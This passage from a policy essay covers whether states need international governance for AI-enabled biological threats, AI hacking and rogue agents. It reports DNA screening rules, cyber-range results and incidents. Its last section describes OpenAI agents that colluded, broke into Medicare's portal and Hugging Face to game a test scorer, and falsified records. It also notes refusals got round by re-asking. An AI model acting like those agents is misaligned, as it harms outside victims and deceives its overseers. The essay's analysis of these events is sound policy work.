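The United States has gone part of the way. Earlier federal guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommended that suppliers and makers of benchtop machines check sequences and customers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, explains how it will work once it takes full effect in October 2027:

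- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
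- Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

Private laboratories and individuals are not covered, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to change. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill that would bind all suppliers selling to American customers and subject them to audits and simulated attacks. Neither bill had become law when NTI published its analysis.

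Even a complete American law would leave a gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports an objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the November policy applies only inside the United States. An American purchasing rule does not cover an order between a buyer and a supplier who are both abroad, though the resulting disease could still reach the United States. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. When the article appeared, shortly before the new American policy, China had no mandatory national screening, although some of its largest suppliers screened voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, but these are not necessarily legally binding.

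Hopkins suggests that America could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of suppliers that sell to its market. This resembles the airline association that refuses bags from careless members. It should work well on suppliers that export to the United States but poorly on those that sell only in their own countries, and a determined attacker would look for a supplier in the second group. Market pressure could therefore greatly reduce the gap in screening without improving the weakest supplier.

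Common standards already exist for suppliers that want them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes the Chinese companies BGI and GenScript, follow a shared protocol. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, offers suppliers a basic screening tool called the Common Mechanism. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with ISO's voluntary international technical standards. But there is no global requirement to use any of these, and no way for one government to learn whether another's suppliers do so.

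Governments seem to have better incentives to screen than firms do. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that every £1 the United Kingdom spent on screening would avert £3.50 of losses. If the estimate holds when only Britain acts, screening is like the cheapest precaution in the two-state model, which each state takes whatever the other does. China has the same interest in avoiding an outbreak on its own soil, so neither country needs the threat of a penalty to have a reason to screen. But a careful state still faces risk from abroad when another government has not yet acted or cannot supervise its suppliers. Technical help, shared software and pressure from large customers may do more to reduce that risk than a treaty with sanctions.

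The research organisation RAND makes a stronger argument for shared procedures. An attacker might use several AI models and several suppliers, so that no single developer or supplier sees enough to be alarmed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's conclusion that the pattern appears only when someone combines the signals from all of them, which requires a central system that no single organisation can provide. If the suppliers are in different countries, no single government can easily provide it either. Countries would have to agree on what to report, to whom, and how to protect the trade secrets of honest customers.

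### A ban without inspectors

Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and obliges its members to prevent these activities on their territory. The ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council would largely repeat these commitments.

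The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Its negotiators left out inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme. Members began to negotiate a verification protocol in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets.

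Those objections were convenient for a country with a large biotechnology industry, but they describe a real difficulty. Equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small weapons project may look like any other laboratory. An inspector would often have to judge what people intended to do. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, similarly told The Irish Times that the information that helps someone create a weapon also helps someone create an antidote.

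In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Software might help inspectors search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But it would need data that governments agreed to share, and inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious sites. AI does not resolve the disagreements about secrecy that helped end the verification talks in 2001.

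The Convention still lacks such a system. In December 2025 a UN disarmament meeting received expert recommendations from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, that would make national governments and companies responsible for many of the safeguards. They include standards for testing highly capable models before release and biosecurity assessments before developers build specialised biological models. These precautions against misuse would not reveal a secret state programme. That is a serious limit, because RAND concludes that access controls may not stop states or other well-resourced groups and that countering them has to rely more on deterrence. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement from AI could matter more to a state than a large one to a lone attacker, since the state already has the specialists and equipment to use it.

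Scientists from rival countries have found it easier to agree than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and produced a consensus statement. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. They urged states to recognise the spread of AI tools for cyber attack and biological misuse as a common threat and to work together on prevention, as 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports. They also warned that non-state groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level attack methods within a year, but that forecast concerned cyber attacks. Although the statement binds no government, it shows that experts in China and the West can describe the biological danger in the same terms,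 which is useful for negotiators.

### Would defence at home be enough?

A state could focus on surviving outbreaks wherever they begin. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. The United Kingdom is trying to speed up some of this work with AI. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the country's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in government funding and promises of up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will first focus on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

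Such defences have a large advantage over screening because they help against accidents, natural diseases and hostile states as well as against a customer who gives a false name. A government would want many of them even if nobody misused AI, so it would gain less from an agreement. Good defences may also deter attackers, who would expect an attack to achieve little.

Vaccines are a limited defence because they take time to develop and produce. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began its mass vaccination programme in December. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days from identifying a new threat to having a vaccine ready for use. If infections doubled every week unchecked, they would increase more than 16,000-fold in fourteen weeks, which is roughly the target time. Manufacturers would still have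 to produce the vaccine in quantity. ChinaTalk estimates that Covid, at its worst, cost the American economy about $26 billion a day. A faster vaccine is therefore worth a great deal, but even a very fast one arrives after much of the harm has begun.

Protective equipment can fill part of the gap. A good respirator blocks airborne particles as soon as someone puts it on, even if nobody has identified the disease. But the state must have bought enough respirators beforehand, and people must wear them properly. The state could probably equip hospital staff and power workers first, while much of the population stayed at home. A large stockpile could therefore keep a country running even if it didn't protect everyone.

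Whether this is enough depends on the disease. If it does not spread, rapid treatment and good policing may keep the damage within what states already tolerate from terrorism, and international governance looks closer to optional. A severe contagious disease is the strongest case for the strict reading because the loss could be so large, but the evidence does not show how likely AI makes such an attack, so it cannot establish that reading. The evidence better supports the cost reading, because checking DNA orders is cheap compared with closing an economy until a vaccine arrives. A state that relies on its own defences must pay for them and still suffer the first weeks of an outbreak.

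A country's defence at home also depends partly on other countries. Surveillance detects a disease only after people have caught it, and if the outbreak starts abroad, the first useful samples and case reports are in another country's hospitals. A government that learns of the outbreak two weeks late loses two weeks of vaccine development, however good its laboratories are.

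## Do AI-enabled cyber threats make states depend on one another?

Computers in different countries run much of the same software. A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Seoul may use the same operating system, web browser and many of the same smaller components, some of which volunteers maintain. Anyone who finds a flaw in this software can use it against people in every country that runs it. If the software's maker finds the flaw first and issues a correction, called a patch, all of these people can protect themselves by installing it.

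The WannaCry attack of May 2017 went through all these stages. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret to use for spying. Someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to lock computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, many of which had not installed the patch. Precautions by either the US government or the hospitals could have spared British patients.

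Cyber security therefore combines two of the kinds of effort described earlier. Finding and fixing a flaw depends on the best single effort, because one capable team anywhere can do it for everybody. Installing the patch is a local effort that mostly protects whoever installs it. It also protects others somewhat, because attackers take over poorly secured machines in one country and use them against another. Komaitis (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* that networks of such machines have disrupted hospitals, pipelines and banks abroad.

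Attackers also benefit from the best single effort, since one of them can find a flaw and share it with the rest. A patch draws attention to the flaw it corrects, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release. If AI makes flaws easier to find, both sides gain, and the outcome depends largely on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers exploit them.

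### What can the models do?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to break into them. An attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

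AISI has since tested newer models and harder networks:

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
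| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the source of the May results, also estimates the rate of progress. It measures the longest tasks, in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The exact figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long people would need. AISI also limits how much text a model may process, so its results understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.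 But the direction of the trend has been the same however AISI measured it.

The Last Ones had weak security and nobody defending it, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which was intended to be more realistic and has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

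Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

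The largest open question is therefore how much an alert defender reduces a model's chances of success. The tests do show that a skilled attack on an unwatched network has become cheap. States that once had to worry mainly about the few governments with large teams of hackers may now have to worry about far more people in many more countries.

### What have attackers done with them?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign that used its Claude model, and attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each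 operation. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

Outsiders could not check much of this, because Anthropic published few technical details. Still, the case helps answer two of the four questions. People in one country used a model that ran in another to harm victims in several more. Anthropic's monitoring was the foreign precaution that mattered. Because Claude ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, the company could notice the campaign, close the accounts and warn the targets. The victims' governments had no say over how closely Anthropic monitored the use of its model.

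Other attackers have since turned to models that nobody monitors. ARTEX, a free tool published in the summer of 2026, directs AI models to carry out the stages of an intrusion. Users supply the model, which can be American or Chinese. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it against organisations across the world since at least August, and in some intrusions they gained privileged access in under three hours. Thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

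The same alert describes how an intrusion at one supplier can spread. Attackers compromised a cloud backup service, which the FBI says gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. NDTV Profit's account of the alert, *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, mentions only attempted sign-ins, so fewer intrusions may have succeeded. ARTEX's developer, reportedly a Chinese cyber security engineer, withdrew it in October and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that copies continued to circulate.

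American officials have also blamed Chinese AI for a particular attack. In October 2026 hackers disabled refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets and attacked the country's public blood bank. Shops in Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Finland and Estonia reported similar attacks. France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 12 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the attackers had used a Chinese model and that such models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

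Bessent gave no public technical evidence for his claim about France, as a Chinese professor pointed out in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper has an obvious interest in rejecting the claim, but International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) also describes it as not independently substantiated. Bessent may have had intelligence that he could not publish, but until someone produces it, his claim deserves little weight.

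The broader claim that attackers use Chinese models has better evidence. The FBI cites analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, in which Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's cheaper ones dominated. It attributes their popularity to low cost, reasonable ability and few refusals when the user presents the work as authorised security testing. The copies that researchers could examine may not be typical. The finding also does not show that attackers needed Chinese models, since ARTEX works with Claude and GPT too.

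Similar caution applies to reports in December that hackers tied to China had used ARTEX to enter American government systems. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* attributes the suspicion to unnamed officials. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's public alert does not link the breaches to ARTEX or China. Microsoft separately found that a China-aligned group had used the tool against hundreds of organisations, but this does not establish who entered the American systems.

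### How long do one country's limits last?

American controls can give most of the world only temporary protection from AI models that hack well, because open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, and most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models. It finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was as good at short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

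Estimates for AI in general are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months. In 2024, according to Özcan and colleagues, it found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

The lag varies with the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. But AISI and CAISI found a much larger gap when they jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July, on tasks that included turning a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%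 overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). An attacker who needs the very best model may therefore have to wait longer than the headline lag suggests.

Price and safeguards also matter to attackers. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests, and when V4-Pro sometimes refused, AISI got past this by asking again. For attacking thousands of ordinary targets, a weaker model that costs a seventieth as much and can run on the attacker's own computers may be more useful than a stronger one that might get its user reported.

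Even models that stay on a company's own servers may help foreign rivals catch up. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese firms of training their models on the output of American ones, using intermediaries to evade limits on where the American companies sell. These U.S. agencies are hardly neutral, but if they are right, keeping a model's parameters secret does not stop foreign rivals from copying some of its abilities.

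Limiting access to American models therefore gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it to find and repair flaws. If the lag of four to seven months had applied to Mythos Preview, freely available models would have matched it between August and November 2026. With the same lag, they would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, between January and April 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because AISI warns that its comparison cannot predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026.

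An agreement that also covered Chinese developers could lengthen the delay. China has its own reasons to want such an agreement. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chinese companies and hospitals are also exposed to criminals who use Chinese open-weight models, because these models are available to every attacker, including those in China.

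But China also gains from releasing AI models openly. Open release wins customers and influence for Chinese companies, and it gives the state's hackers tools that no American company can monitor. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, describes these models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight" in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. If these gains outweigh the danger to China, reassurance about American behaviour will not persuade it to hold back, and the two countries face an enforcement problem.

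### Sharing the defence: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix software flaws before similar models spread. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

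All eleven partners were based in the United States, and none was a government. AISI could test the model, which gave Britain early warning. China could expect no access, because Anthropic does not sell to companies under Chinese control. Governments without the access they wanted had to rely on the choices of a private company and the US government behind it. Access can also be withdrawn, as foreign users found in June 2026.

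Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unfixed for 27 years. Mozilla, which also had early access, said that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. These repairs protected people in countries with no access to Mythos, so a Chinese user who updated Firefox gained as much as an American one. This is what one would expect when security depends on the best single effort.

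Other software did not benefit in this way. A country's tax office or electricity company often runs custom programs, which Apple and Microsoft have no reason to examine. To check these programs, a government needs the tool or someone it trusts to use it. Komaitis argues that countries without advanced defensive AI will become easier targets and that the damage will spread to others. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, especially where companies in several countries share suppliers.

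Repairs also lagged behind discovery in Glasswing. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that does not break anything else, and persuade users to install it. For poorly funded software projects, money and skilled people may help more than another model that finds flaws.

Glasswing provided shared defence without a treaty. A company organised it privately, and much of the benefit still crossed borders. Its weakness is that the company could choose the beneficiaries. An international agreement could give other governments a dependable claim to early warnings, or to help with software that matters only to them. But it would have to deal with the fact that a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to a government's spies as to its defenders.

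### The rules that states have already accepted

In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage infrastructure that provides essential services to the public, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts. They should also encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, share known remedies, and respond when another state asks for help. If states followed them, these norms would provide much of what a country exposed to weaknesses in other countries' systems would want.

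A UN working group later applied the norms to AI. Its final report, which states adopted by consensus in 2025, recognised that AI models had made malicious activity easier and that AI systems themselves need to be secure. (Komaitis says the group repeatedly failed to agree on final reports, but states did agree on this one.) *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed detailed treatment. It also argues that states apply the norms unevenly and that violations have few consequences.

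The French case fits that judgement. If France is right to blame Iran, the attack that reached a national blood bank looks like a clear breach of the norm on essential services. France promised consequences, but the norms provide no court and no agreed penalty. Compliance is hard to measure, however. Governments publicise attacks but rarely learn of those a rival decided against, so a list of breaches cannot show that the norms have no effect.

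The norms do not clearly forbid spying, and governments that want to keep doing it are unlikely to agree on a rule against it. Asked about Chinese espionage after the December reports, President Trump replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Governments may also keep software flaws secret so their spies can use them, as the United States did before WannaCry, which leaves their own citizens and everyone else exposed.

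Two treaties deal with cybercriminals. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, requires its members to criminalise acts such as unauthorised access to computers and to help one another with investigations and electronic evidence. The United States and most European countries belong, but Russia and China do not. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, offers similar cooperation to all states and enters into force once 40 have ratified it. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use its broad powers to pursue critics.

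Such treaties help when the attacker's government is willing to make an arrest, but they do little about hackers who work for that government or are protected by it. They also deal mostly with punishment after an attack, and AI shortens the time in which police in two countries would have to act. Neither treaty sets safeguards for AI models or conditions for publishing their parameters.

### Would good defence at home be enough?

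Haigh's response to the Zero Energy result supports those who would concentrate on defence. He told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install patches within hours, watch for intruders, keep tested backups and retire equipment they can no longer protect. He admitted that none of this advice was new and said that only the urgency had changed. In his view, the tools to protect Britain from both conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist.

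The French attack also suggests that simple measures can do much to improve security. The hackers reached refrigerator controls that were connected to the internet. Before Bessent spoke, China's security ministry had advised stronger passwords and fewer remote connections. French shops could have taken those steps without an agreement with Iran or China, and the steps would have helped whichever AI model the attackers used, if any.

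Cyber attacks are also easier to contain and recover from than a contagious disease. An organisation can often disconnect a damaged system, restore it from a backup and carry on, and a successful attack on one company does not automatically spread to the next. A state can therefore fail to stop some ordinary theft and disruption and still reach a level of security it considers tolerable, so the strict reading is hard to defend for these threats.

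The claim that states depend on one another is more plausible for an attack that disabled power, water and hospitals in many places at once, because backups help little when the people restoring systems from them have no electricity. AISI's results make such an attack easier to imagine, but they come from small networks without active defenders, so they do not establish that AI could carry it out or that a state's own defences would fail to stop it.

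Even a careful state has gaps it cannot close quickly. Hospitals keep old machines because replacing them is expensive, and small firms may have nobody to install a patch within hours. Britain has one of the more capable cyber agencies, yet some online services of its Department for Work and Pensions went down for days after an AI-powered hack. The Canadian government and the European Commission also suffered AI-assisted attacks at about that time, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These cases show that defences were inadequate, but they don't show that adequate defences were impossible.

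The evidence better supports the reading that international governance makes national security less costly. Finding a flaw in common software once and sharing the patch is much cheaper than having every country search for it separately. Delaying the free release of the most capable hacking models would give all defenders more time, and that decision rests mainly with developers in two countries. But software companies already issue patches worldwide to keep their customers, so a state can receive most of them without an agreement. An agreement would help more if it gave the state access to advance warnings and defensive models, especially if the state is small and has no frontier developer. Even with an agreement, the state would still have to get its hospitals to install the patches.

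## Do AI agents that exceed their authority threaten other states?

In several of the intrusions that came to light in 2026, an AI agent went beyond what its developer had authorised and entered someone else's computers. The developer had given the agent a task, usually in the developer's own testing or training, and unlike in ordinary hacking, no person chose the victim.

Some of the answers to the four questions change when an agent exceeds its authority. The harm starts in a laboratory, so the foreign precautions that matter most are those of a few publicly known companies. The harm still arrives over the internet, and a well-protected system is as useful against such an agent as against a criminal. A threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that nobody planned, although it might make developers more careful. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, because an agent that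 ignores its instructions is a poor product and may damage their systems first.

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

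The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The Australian government learned of the intrusion later than it thought acceptable. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited about a month before telling anyone in Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for public tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later.

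| Stage of the delay | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it, by 12 August | up to 54 | OpenAI, by watching its agents as they worked |
| From then until OpenAI's email on 10 September | at least 29 | OpenAI, or a rule that set a deadline |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 | The Australian government |

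The email therefore arrived 83 days after the intrusion. (The figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.) A duty to notify foreign governments within a few days of discovering an incident would have removed most of the second delay. It would not have shortened the first delay, which was the longest, because OpenAI could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. A notification agreement is much more useful if developers also have to monitor their agents.

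Australia already had a way to talk to the company. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email and some weeks after OpenAI had documented the intrusion. It is not clear whether Altman knew of it by then. But a government that can meet a company's head may still need an agreed rule about what the company must tell it.

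The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations without publishing the findings. One recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. Some headlines announced mandatory reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no new duty. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, however, that national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to report incidents. He also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

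A parliamentary inquiry into AI has also asked about existing law, and the Australian Federal Police told it that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, which the lack of an investigation does not establish. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further incidents. The company is unlikely to be penalised. Kunreuther and Heal doubted that legal liability would make airlines pay for the risks they impose on each other, and so far it has not made OpenAI pay for the risks it imposed in this case.

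### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is weaker evidence of harm between states. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have headquarters in the United States, so one government could regulate both. The attack is important because outsiders learned so much about what the agents did and why.

Most of this comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

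OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to pass the test. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt, says that the agents took less than four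 hours to find a general way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. Either way, hundreds of agents broke into an outside company to improve their scores, so the difference hardly matters to the victim. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

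Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the rest from moving private data. Agents falsified records in more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials, and Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it.

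The investigators' access to the transcripts makes their review better evidence than a company's unsupported account, but the review has limits. The investigators covered only one week in detail and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says that the text discloses any removal important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that such a review is no substitute for a full investigation of the causes. The investigators made only three short visits, at OpenAI's invitation, whereas some developers have since promised permanent embedded evaluators.

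OpenAI accepts much of the blame. It had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. OpenAI later found that adding the product's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If its monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI's alarms led it to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

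OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company says the delay was costly. So a developer will sometimes take a costly precaution without a treaty, at least after an embarrassing accident. But the pause applied to one company, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

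### How often does this happen?

Other developers have had such incidents too. Besides Anthropic's four cases, mentioned earlier, Meta has disclosed a breach. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. In September, a week before the Medicare news, OpenAI revealed six more cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents, ITPro reports.

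Disclosures don't reliably show which developer is most careless, because the developers that search hardest for incidents find the most. They do suggest that even a very low rate of serious cases, a handful among billions of runs, can lead to several incidents a year at a company operating on that scale.

Britain's AISI has measured such behaviour under controlled conditions. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them (about 8%). In another set, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

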